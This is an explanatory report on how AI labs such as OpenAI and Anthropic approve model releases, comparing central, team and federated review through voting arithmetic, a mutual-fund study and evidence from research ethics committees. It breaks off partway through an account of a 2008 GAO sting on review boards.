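# Central versus distributed safety review of model releases inside AI labs

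## Who approves a model release today

AI labs are companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Before a lab releases a new model, its staff test it, use it in their own work and judge whether it is safe enough to release. A *release* makes a new or changed model available to people outside the lab. *Internal deployment* is use of a model by the lab's own staff or systems, which often starts before release and sometimes happens without one. Labs make a similar judgement about *risky research*, meaning training runs, evaluations or experiments that could cause harm even if no model is released.

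A lab can have a single committee approve releases for the whole company, let the team that built a model approve its own work, or have reviewers inside the teams handle ordinary cases and escalate the hard ones. The choice matters most where the possible harm is extreme. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's procedure for handling its models' most dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most changes to a model come nowhere near that threshold, so a reviewer has to spot the rare dangerous case while spending most of the year on harmless ones.

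### From training run to update

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the life of a model intended for sale into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. People can also refuse approval at points other than these two formal reviews.

The researchers in charge of a training run can stop it, and so can whoever allocates its computing power. Formal review happens during training only for the most worrying models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds of dangerous capability. A model at the *High* threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and must have adequate safeguards before release. A model at the *Critical* threshold creates an unprecedented new route to severe harm and must have safeguards during development, whether or not anyone plans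 to release it. If forecasts point to severe risk before release, the company also reviews an intermediate version of the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards.

In the next stage, evaluation, every model covered by the Preparedness Framework goes through a set of automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Slower work can follow, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or an outside group runs a laboratory study. Reviewers who object at this stage tend to do so by requesting another test. The people running the tests also have some influence, because the report on the results should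 include any observation that affects how to interpret them.

Then the lab's own staff start using the model. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) even when only staff will use them, if they substantially advance what the company's systems can do. A lab can also withdraw access after staff have started using a model. By July 2026, OpenAI had paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after seeing kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

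At release, the decision moves up to senior people. Reviewers read the test results and the plan for safeguards, an executive decides, and directors may be able to intervene.

Safety review can continue after release because labs keep changing models that customers already use. Under OpenAI's framework, a change in the conditions of use can trigger a new review, such as letting customers train the model further on their own data or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) fall under the framework if their capability rises unexpectedly. Otherwise, a model derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal obligations, adds a check every six months,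 when OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if, for instance, capabilities have not materially changed or a stronger model is due in less than a month.

The rule on updates is awkward because somebody has to measure an update before anyone can know that its capability rose unexpectedly. OpenAI's central safety group settles doubtful cases about what the framework covers, but only those that somebody brings to it. The people shipping a small update therefore have the first chance to block it.

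### Three arrangements

In *central review*, one body examines proposed releases from every team in the lab and either decides whether to approve them or recommends a decision. It can hold all teams to one standard, but its members know each system less well than the people who built it, and they depend on the evidence they are given.

*Team sign-off* means that the team that built or owns the system approves its release. That team knows the system best, but it also most wants to see it ship.

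In *federated review*, reviewers placed in the teams decide under common rules and refer some cases to a central body. A *referral rule* determines which cases they must refer. A reviewer who sits with a product team might clear a routine update in an afternoon but have to refer any change that gives the model access to a new tool. The arrangement is meant to keep the team's knowledge without leaving the decision to people whose launch depends on it. Its success depends heavily on the referral rule and on whom the reviewers answer to.

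A lab can use all of these at once, with team sign-off for small updates and a central body for launches. A committee that only advises still counts as central review, even though an executive may overrule it every time.

### Catching more and blocking more

A *miss* is a dangerous case that the review lets through. A *false alarm* is a safe case that the review blocks or delays. The *catch rate* is the share of dangerous cases that the review stops or corrects.

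A review can block more cases than another and still have a lower catch rate. Suppose a lab considers 200 cases in a year, 10 of which are dangerous. One review blocks 50 cases, including 6 of the dangerous ones. Another blocks 15, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The first has a catch rate of 60 percent and raises 44 false alarms, while the second has a catch rate of 80 percent and raises 7.

The stricter-looking review does beat chance, since blocking 50 of the 200 cases at random would stop an average of 2.5 of the 10 dangerous ones. Blocking all 200 would catch every dangerous case but also produce 190 false alarms. A catch rate therefore means little without the number of false alarms, and a fair comparison of two arrangements measures which catches more at the same number of false alarms.

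Counting refusals also understates how many dangerous cases reviewers catch. If a reviewer sends a model back for a better filter and approves it a week later, the reviewer has caught a dangerous case, but the lab records no blocked release. OpenAI wants its central group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so if the process works there, many of the dangerous cases the group catches should be fixed this way.

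Reviewers also miss dangerous cases that never reach them. If only 5 of the same 10 dangerous cases reach a central committee and it stops all 5, the committee has caught every dangerous case it saw, but the lab's catch rate is 50 percent. Comparing central review with the alternatives requires the lab's rate, which is harder to measure because real cases aren't labeled as dangerous or safe.

### OpenAI: a committee advises and the chief executive decides

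OpenAI's central body is the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. For a covered model, the group reviews two documents. Based on the test results in the Capabilities Report, it can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper investigation. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk. Based on this report, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different form of release.

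According to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including the decision to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also act without the group's participation, and OpenAI says explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A chief executive who disliked the group's advice could therefore overrule it immediately and replace the members within a year.

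The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives and can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, describes a stronger power for the committee, "supposedly" an effective right of approval that extends to halting releases. Under a right of approval, nothing ships until the committee agrees, whereas under a power of reversal, the model ships unless directors learn of the problem and object in time. Once a lab has published a model's weights, reversing the decision cannot recall the copies. Appendix B describes a power of reversal.

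The Frontier Governance Framework does not change this structure. It uses a much lower threshold for serious risk, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight for European Union purposes. It refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who approves a deployment.

That appendix dates from April 2025 and is becoming outdated. OpenAI wrote then that it had no model at the Critical threshold and expected to revise the framework before it had one. A rewrite was under way in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had designated its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, making Astra the first model to reach that level.

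### Anthropic: two officers decide and the board hears afterward

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, the central document is a Risk Report covering all the company's publicly deployed models and its riskiest internal ones. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, which other staff and usually some trusted outsiders then criticise. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two judge whether the assessment is adequate and settle any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The policy has no counterpart to the Safety Advisory Group.

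Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. Either may be able to block a release, or the chief executive's view may prevail, which would make the officer closer to an adviser.

After making their decision, the two officers send it, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees who can elect board members. Neither the board nor the Trust normally has to agree. The policy contains no step for reversing an approval, though the directors could presumably do so through their general authority over the chief executive. The Trust can require an external review of a report, and it must approve the choice of external reviewers.

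A lab may defend releasing a risky model by arguing that competitors' models already pose much the same danger, so its own adds little. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, and if it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. OpenAI may lower its safeguards on similar grounds if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer, but the Preparedness Framework names no additional approver. Anthropic's rule seems better designed on this point, since an executive under commercial pressure will find it easy to accept an argument based on competitors' behaviour.

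The process is weaker on timing, because Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with each release. A much more capable public model requires its own published analysis at release. For an internal model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish after determining that the model poses significantly more risk than earlier ones, and staff may already be using it by then. When the company deploys such a model internally between reports, the next report discusses how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions as they arise, so the officer can block a deployment beforehand, but the fuller examination may come later.

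These two officers also exercise more judgement than the policy's first version required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy tied each level of capability to required protections and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place. Since February 2026 the company has relied mainly on arguments about risk, saying that fixed lists of future controls had proved too rigid. It had already stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, partly because the best tests changed too often for the board to pre-approve them. Deciding whether to believe an argument takes more judgement than checking whether a protection exists. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out Claude Opus 4.6 having crossed one threshold, on the automation of AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

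The formal structures compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Not named | Internal subject matter experts |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff and, usually, trusted outsiders |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Directors' part | Committee can review; board can reverse | Board and Trust hear afterward; both must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
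| Who picks the central reviewers | Company leadership | Not stated |

Other developers have made broadly similar commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists accountability through internal and external oversight as an element these policies share. METR also stresses that each policy is unique, so the two structures in the table are poor guides to what a third lab does.

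### The checks beneath the central body

Both labs combine central and distributed review. Senior people make the central judgement using evidence that specialists below them have produced and, in effect, already approved. OpenAI's list of covered deployments works as a referral rule, which is one part of federated review. The other part, placing reviewers with the authority to decide inside the teams, appears in neither lab's document.

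The labs publish less detail about roles below the top level. Appendix B covers the Safety Advisory Group's appointment, terms, chair and duties, as well as an urgent procedure for fast-moving risks. But OpenAI writes only that the results "are compiled into a Capabilities Report", which the group relies on, without saying who compiles it. Anthropic does mention its "internal subject matter experts", but doesn't say how many there are, whom they report to, or whether they also work on the models they assess.

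This gap became a practical matter in the summer of 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Appendix B would read the same either way, so an auditor who had only that text could not tell whether the Safety Advisory Group's evidence came from a specialist unit or from the team waiting to launch the model. In the second case, a central body would review the conclusion, but the launch team would sign off on the facts behind it.

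When labs do describe working-level approvals, they mostly describe security checks. OpenAI wants more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. In safeguard plans published in October 2024, Anthropic proposed that several people authorise access to model weights and that its security team review changes to infrastructure. These checks guard against theft and tampering, but they don't specify who in a product team can decide that an update is too small to refer for safety review.

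Ordinary employees at both companies can also report suspected breaches of the policy. Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 of its employees, and a version with minimal redactions with all staff who hold regular clearance, so someone who ran a test can notice if the report describes it wrongly. This is a real safeguard that takes little effort, but it lets employees object without giving them the power to delay a release.

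Anthropic's October 2024 account of its first year under the policy shows how much depends on this lower level. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and leaving these out can make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, and its internal report disclosed the gaps. If nobody had recorded them, the chief executive and the board would have found a low score as reassuring as the engineer who ran the test did.

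## How one review compares with several: the arithmetic

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, several people judge a model before its release. How much it helps to have more than one reviewer depends on the rule for combining their verdicts and on whether they tend to miss the same problems.

Suppose each reviewer at a lab has a catch rate of 0.70 and a *false alarm rate* of 0.10, meaning that the reviewer blocks 10 percent of safe cases. These figures and those in the later worked examples are hypothetical. Three such reviewers examine every case independently, so if one misses a dangerous case, the others are no more likely to miss it.

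If all three reviewers must approve, a dangerous case gets through only when all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, so the catch rate is 0.973. But a safe case also needs three approvals. The chance of getting them is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, so the false alarm rate rises to 0.271. The table applies the possible rules to a lab with 200 cases a year, 10 of them dangerous.

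| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Dangerous cases caught, of 10 | Safe cases blocked, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.700 | 0.100 | 7.0 | 19 |
| Three, all must approve | 0.973 | 0.271 | 9.7 | 51 |
| Three, majority decides | 0.784 | 0.028 | 7.8 | 5 |
| Three, any one may approve | 0.343 | 0.001 | 3.4 | 0.2 |

Majority voting beats a single reviewer on both measures. When any one of three reviewers can approve a release, the lab is much worse at catching dangerous models than with a single reviewer, because a team that two reviewers have turned down can still ship if the third agrees.

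The general formula comes from Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. If each of n reviewers approves a case with probability p, and release needs at least k approvals, the case gets through with probability

h(k, n, p) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n. Here p is 0.30 for a dangerous case and 0.90 for a safe one. The catch rate is 1 − h(k, n, 0.30) and the false alarm rate is 1 − h(k, n, 0.90). When all must approve, the catch rate simplifies to 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ, where c is one reviewer's catch rate.

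### What to do with a split verdict

Sah and Stiglitz had started from a simpler case. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares a "hierarchy", in which a project must pass every evaluator in turn, with a "polyarchy", in which any one evaluator can accept it. A lab with a single central committee isn't a hierarchy in this sense, because it evaluates each case only once. If two evaluators each accept a project independently with probability p, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability 2p − p². A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

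The difference between the two is 2p(1 − p), the chance that the evaluators disagree. As Sah and Stiglitz (1985) pointed out in the working paper behind the article, the choice of structure depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth accepting. In the lab with 200 cases, two reviewers would split on about 4 dangerous cases and 34 safe ones, so roughly one in nine disputed cases is dangerous, compared with one in 20 of all cases. A lab that wouldn't release a model with a one-in-nine chance of causing severe harm should let either reviewer block a release.

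Anthropic's policy does not say what happens when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree, and the catch and false alarm rates depend on the answer. If either can block a release, the same hypothetical reviewers have a catch rate of 0.91 and a false alarm rate of 0.19. If the chief executive's view prevails and the officer never changes the chief executive's mind, the rates are those of one reviewer, 0.70 and 0.10.

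The choice between unanimity and a majority of three depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the table, unanimity catches about 1.9 more dangerous cases and blocks 46 more safe ones, so it is the better rule if a miss is more than about 24 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss is clearly far worse than that for severe harm as OpenAI defines it, but probably not for a chatbot update that might be rude to customers.

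A single reviewer can catch more dangerous cases by being stricter, but three reviewers catch more at the same false alarm rate. Suppose a reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve for safe cases and the same curve, shifted upward, for dangerous ones. A single reviewer strict enough to block 27.1 percent of safe cases would then catch about 88 percent of dangerous ones, compared with 97.3 percent for three reviewers whose unanimous approval is required. At the majority rule's false alarm rate of 2.8 percent, the single reviewer would catch only about 46 percent of dangerous cases, compared with 78.4 percent for the majority of three.

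Several reviews take more labour than one. If three reviewers each assess the same 200 cases, that makes 600 reviews. Having them work in sequence and stop at the first objection saves only about 70, because most cases are safe and need all three approvals.

### The limits of majority voting

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, with its chance of error approaching zero. In the running example, a majority of five reviewers has a catch rate of 0.837 and a false alarm rate of 0.009, both better than those of a majority of three.

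Safety review can easily fail the condition that each voter does better than a coin toss. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, distinguishes being right in general from being right given particular facts. When danger is rare, a reviewer can be right almost all the time and still be bad at spotting it. A reviewer with a catch rate of 0.40 and a false alarm rate of 0.10 would judge 175 of the lab's 200 cases correctly. But a majority of three such reviewers would catch only 0.352 of the dangerous cases, less than the 0.40 that one reviewer catches alone, and a larger majority would do worse still. If any one of the three can block a release, they catch 0.784. For dangers that most reviewers overlook, a lab should let a minority stop the release.

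### A test on mutual funds

*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's theory. It covered 153,457 decisions to buy a stock, made by 609 mutual funds between late 2004 and early 2007. Csaszar used analysts' descriptions to sort the funds by how they made decisions. In 233 funds several managers had to agree on each purchase, in 52 each of several managers could buy alone, and the other 324 had a single manager.

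A fund could err by buying a stock that then did worse than the average of the stocks it could have bought, or by passing over one that did better. To compare funds that choose from different stocks, Csaszar compared each fund's errors with those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the stocks that fund could have bought.

The results matched the theory. Funds whose managers could act alone bought an average of 26.1 stocks a quarter, compared with 15.9 where managers had to agree. After adjusting for fund size and type, the funds whose managers could act alone scored 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations lower on missed winners and 0.15 to 0.18 higher on bad purchases. Funds with a single manager fell in between, although their differences from the funds that required agreement weren't statistically significant. Structure had no significant effect on errors in selling, which managers told Csaszar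 was semi-automatic.

These effects are small, and structure alone explained less than 1 percent of the variation in either kind of error. Csaszar also had to assume that managers decided jointly when a description named several without explaining how they worked together. Still, stock prices are so hard to predict that finding any effect is decent evidence that approval rules shift errors in the expected direction.

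The magnitudes in this study don't carry over to safety review. Adding the two error scores gave about zero for every structure, so no type of fund did better overall than picking stocks at random, whereas a safety reviewer can often find real evidence of danger. Missing a winner also costs a fund as much as buying a stock that loses what the winner would have gained. A fund can make up for one bad purchase with many good ones, which a lab can't do after a catastrophic release. Safety reviewers can also send a model back for repairs, an option fund managers don't have with stocks. Because almost every fund used either unanimity or individual authority, the study doesn't test majority voting.

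### When the rule changes the votes

The formulas assume that each reviewer's standards stay the same whatever the rule. Sah and Stiglitz doubted this in their working paper, showing that evaluators have reason to set a lower bar for acceptance when others will recheck their decisions. Piezunka and Schilke found this behaviour in a series of ten experiments in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*. Participants played partners in a venture capital firm and voted on nine start-ups.

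The experiment closest to a safety veto had 232 participants, who were more lenient when their colleagues had more power to block. They voted for an average of 5.26 of nine companies when a single "no" could stop an investment, and 4.66 when it took three. In two other experiments, which compared requiring one approval with requiring two, people's votes shifted enough to offset much of the rule's effect, so the number of investments teams made did not differ significantly.

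A lab that introduces a veto should therefore expect a catch rate below 0.973. Reviewers may also work less carefully when others sign too, which would lower the rate further. Even so, three reviewers with vetoes would catch more than one did before unless each reviewer's catch rate fell from 0.70 to about 0.33. In one of the experiments, the threshold made no detectable difference when participants knew that they had information their teammates lacked, so giving reviewers sole responsibility for some of the evidence may make them less inclined to rely on one another.

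### Missing the same thing together

Independence is the weakest assumption in the example. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" in democratic voting, and the same problem arises in a lab. Reviewers who vote in secret and never confer can still make the same mistake if they all read the same test report. The gaps that Anthropic found in its early evaluations, for instance, could have misled every reader of the results.

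Suppose a shared blind spot makes every reviewer miss the same 20 percent of dangerous cases, and each reviewer still catches 70 percent of the rest. Requiring three approvals now catches 0.8 × 0.973, or 77.8 percent, of dangerous cases. In general, if the blind spot covers a share s of dangerous cases and each reviewer catches a share c of the rest, requiring n approvals catches a share (1 − s)(1 − (1 − c)ⁿ), which can never exceed 1 − s. Additional reviewers soon catch almost no more dangerous cases but continue to block more safe ones. Ten reviewers would catch just under 80 percent of dangerous cases and, if their false alarms remained independent, block 65 percent of safe ones.

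A lab could easily overestimate how many dangerous cases its reviewers catch. Each reviewer in this example catches 56 percent of them. If the lab measured that rate and assumed the reviewers' errors were independent, it would expect three reviewers together to catch 91.5 percent and miss about 9 percent, when they actually miss 22 percent.

Separate teams tend to fail together, at least in software. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson) tested whether independently written programs would fail independently. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined 27 versions of a program written at two universities from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

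The problem also affects labs that use AI models as extra reviewers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two language-model judges in their main group of ten. The ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. This matches the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation, and by that formula no number of such judges would be worth more than about five independent ones. Buying from different suppliers may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge from other vendors.

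The 20 percent blind spot is somewhat pessimistic by comparison. In the three-reviewer model, a correlation of 0.21 on dangerous cases would correspond to a blind spot of about 11 percent, and requiring all three approvals would catch 86 percent of those cases. Human safety reviewers at a lab could be more or less correlated than these AI models, which were not judging releases.

Better evidence improves the catch rate more here than another reviewer would. With three reviewers, a new test that cut the blind spot from 20 to 10 percent would raise the catch rate from 0.778 to 0.876. No number of extra reviewers reading the old results could raise it that much.

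### Specialists who divide the work

The calculations so far assume that every reviewer examines the whole case. Team sign-off usually divides the case, with one team checking whether the model helps with hacking, another checking biology, and a third checking the filters in the product. Each danger is then reviewed at most once, even if the release form has three signatures, so the formula for unanimity doesn't apply.

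Dividing the review among specialists brings more expertise to each part. Suppose specialists catch 85% of the dangers within their own part, while a central panel of generalists catches 70% of all dangers. The specialists will still miss dangers that arise between parts if no team tests the parts together. For example, a model might be harmless by itself and a new search tool harmless with older models, but the two together might find and assemble dangerous instructions.

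Let g be the share of dangers that arise between teams, and assume that the specialists catch none of them. Their overall catch rate is then 0.85(1 − g), which exceeds the panel's 0.70 only if g is below about 18 percent. If the specialists caught a fifth of the dangers between teams, that threshold would rise to 23 percent. In both cases, a fairly modest share of such dangers cancels a large advantage in expertise. The comparison is fair only if both arrangements block the same number of safe cases. Three teams that each independently block 10 percent of safe cases would together block 27 percent.

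Nobody seems to have measured g for AI models, and it probably changes as labs connect models to more tools and to each other. *Organizational Decision Making* uses a formal model to compare delegation to experts, voting, averaging and a single decision-maker. How well each structure performs in the model likewise depends on the breadth of knowledge in the firm and on changes in its environment.

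A lab can also use both. Suppose that of every 100 dangerous cases, 30 arise between teams and 70 fall within some team's part. The specialists catch 59.5 of those 70. An independent central panel then catches 70 percent of the remaining 40.5, or about 28.4. Together they catch about 88 percent of dangerous cases, compared with 59.5 percent for the specialists alone and 70 percent for the panel alone. If each stage independently blocks 10 percent of safe cases, the combination blocks 19 percent.

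Two central panels would do slightly better if their errors were independent, catching 91 percent of dangers at the same false alarm rate. But two groups of generalists reading the same documents are likely to share blind spots, and a shared blind spot covering 20 percent of dangers would cut their catch rate to 73 percent. Specialists who run their own tests are less likely to make mistakes on the same cases as the panel.

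The 88 percent also depends on the panel having its own evidence. If it relies on the specialists' test results, it will seldom notice what those tests missed. Suppose it catches only 20 percent of the dangers the specialists overlooked in their own parts, but still catches 70 percent of those between teams. The combined rate falls to about 83 percent, and 21 of the 23 percentage points the panel adds come from dangers between teams. A central panel with little time should therefore spend most of it on how the parts of a system work together, rather than on rereading each team's conclusions.

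## What research ethics committees show about local and central review

Medical researchers in the United States have worked under both local and central review. An *institutional review board* (IRB) must approve most US research on human subjects before it starts. For decades, each hospital or university in a large study used its own board, so dozens of boards could judge the same plan. Most federally funded studies now use one board for all sites. Researchers and auditors have sent the same application to several boards, which shows how much reviewers disagree.

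### How the boards work

Congress made these boards a condition of federal health research funding in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study. In that study, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men, some of them with syphilis, and did not offer the infected men penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. This history appears in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

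A board needs at least five members from varied backgrounds, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and nobody with a conflict of interest may take part in a review. It can approve a study, require changes or refuse. Kutz (2009) explained to Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that the members must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the knowledge to be gained. They also check that participants will give informed consent and that the study protects their privacy. After approval, the board reviews the study again at least once a year.

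Two sets of federal rules govern this work. The Common Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shares with other agencies, covers research that the government funds or conducts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, including trials that companies pay for.

### One board for the whole study

Under a *single IRB*, one board reviews a study for all participating sites. The main argument for it is that separate reviews waste work. HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan for speeding up clinical trials, says that dozens of sites may separately evaluate an identical document "without any corresponding benefit to research participants".

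The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced in 2016 that it expected the multi-site studies it funds to use a single IRB. The policy took effect in 2018, and the Common Rule extended the requirement to nearly all federally funded human research in 2020, according to DIA Global Forum's *The FDA sIRB Power Shift and Its Impact on Clinical Research Efficiency*.

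Drug and device trials without federal money are still outside the requirement. Congress told the FDA to align its rules with the Common Rule by December 13, 2019. The agency published its proposal, *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), almost three years late, and Ropes & Gray's *Inching Toward Harmonization* (2024) noted that it had not been finalised by February 2024. In its 2026 plan, HHS describes the FDA as only "considering rulemaking", which sounds like a step back from a published proposal. Mintz's *FDA Flux* (2026), a law firm newsletter, described it the same way in August. A company testing a new drug at 40 hospitals may therefore still face 40 reviews, though it can choose to use one board.

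### The same application, different verdicts

American researchers have found since at least the early 1980s that research ethics boards disagree with one another. Goldman and Katz (1982) sent deliberately flawed research plans to boards at medical schools and found that the boards applied ethical and scientific standards inconsistently. McWilliams and colleagues (2003) followed one genetic study through review at its many sites and found that the boards disagreed even about how risky it was.

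More recent evidence comes from England, which has 67 research ethics committees under one national body, the Health Research Authority. The Authority sometimes sends a real application to about 20 of them and compares the minutes. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two of these exercises. One application proposed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections, and the other proposed testing "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who share a bed with their parents.

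The committees knew that these were exercises, and they could not question the researchers as they normally would. Gale and colleagues avoided both problems in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*. They submitted a real trial to 12 committees without saying that they would compare the decisions. The trial concerned feeding premature babies around the time of a blood transfusion. A researcher attended six of the meetings and was available by phone for the others.

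| Application | Committees | Refusals | Chance that two committees disagree on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 6 | 51% |
| Sleep boxes | 20 | 5 | 39% |
| Premature babies | 12 | 3 | 41% |

The last column, calculated from the split of verdicts, gives the chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen committees would refuse. In the first two exercises, the remaining committees all gave provisional opinions, meaning they wanted changes before approving. In the third, the remaining nine eventually approved the trial, eight of them after an exchange of letters.

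Unless both verdicts were defensible, these splits imply a minimum error rate. Nine of the 15 committees were wrong if the herbal trial should have been refused, and six were wrong if it should not have been, so at least 40 percent erred. For the other two applications, the minimum is 25 percent. The exercises cannot show which committees were right, because nobody had planted a danger in the applications.

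A single committee would have removed the disagreement without making the decision more accurate. Suppose the premature babies trial had needed separate approval at each of 12 hospitals, and their committees had voted as these 12 did. Nine hospitals would have joined. If one of the 12 committees, picked at random, had decided for all the hospitals, there would have been a 75 percent chance that every hospital could join and a 25 percent chance that none could. The average is nine hospitals either way, but with a single committee the whole trial depends on which one is picked.

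The same holds for dangerous studies. If each of ten local boards catches 70 percent of dangerous studies (an invented figure) and decides only for its own site, an average of three sites will run a given dangerous study. With one such board for all ten sites, there is a 30 percent chance that every site will run it. Local review does better than a single board only when one board's objection reaches the others, or when the researchers respond to it by changing the study everywhere. But if each local board could veto the whole study, a study with a 25 percent chance of refusal at each board would get past ten independent boards only about 6 percent of the time.

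### Arguing about wording and missing a danger

Much of the disagreement is about how to phrase leaflets, which makes it much less worrying. UK trial staff interviewed for *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* complained mostly about small differences in the wording committees wanted or in how committees wanted researchers to approach patients. One clinician thought committees felt a need to adjust leaflets to justify their role.

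The minutes that Trace and Kolstoe read fit this complaint. They sorted the comments on the herbal trial into 130 themes, only eight of which came up in more than half the committees. Most of the others were administrative, including 37 about the information sheet for participants and 11 about consent forms. With the sleep boxes, 19 of the 20 committees commented on the use of the box, but more commented on typing errors, grammar, formatting or the title (12) than on where parents should put the box (11).

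Trace and Kolstoe also gave each committee a consistency score, the share of its themes that more than half of the committees raised. The average score was 0.23 for the herbal application, 0.35 for the sleep box application and 0.32 for the premature babies application. The score is a reasonable way to find committees with unusual preferences, but it would be a bad target for safety reviewers, because a committee that raised a real danger everyone else had missed would lower its own score.

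Three of the 12 committees refused the premature babies trial for a different reason. Parents who did not want their baby enrolled would have had to opt out. All 12 committees discussed this, but these three thought such consent was ethically invalid. The committees had the same facts and disagreed about principle, so a national rule on opt-out consent would have settled the matter, but more evidence would not. A central body is well placed to write such a rule, even if local reviewers then apply it.

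It is harder to tell from the minutes whether committees overlooked dangers. Ten of the 15 that reviewed the herbal trial commented on worsening infections or side effects. The other five may have missed the problem or been satisfied with the researchers' precautions.

Direct observation of American boards gives more reason for concern. Lidz and colleagues recorded 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions, and *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises the results. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88 percent of the reviews. In 21 percent of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, nobody discussed how to reduce the risk. In half of the reviews, nobody compared the risks with the benefits. Some members may have settled these points for themselves before the meeting, but comparing risks with benefits is central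 to a board's job, and a board that skips it while correcting the consent form is using its time badly.

A lab could easily fall into the same habit, because suggesting clearer wording in a safety report is easier than finding a flaw in a test of a model's hacking ability, which takes skill and time. The number of changes reviewers request is therefore a poor measure of how much danger they remove.

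### Choosing a lenient board

In 2008 GAO investigators invented a medical device company, whose address was a mailbox, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device's features matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators wrote a deliberately vague research plan using information from the internet, forged a medical licence and a CV for a surgeon, and then looked for a board to approve the plan.

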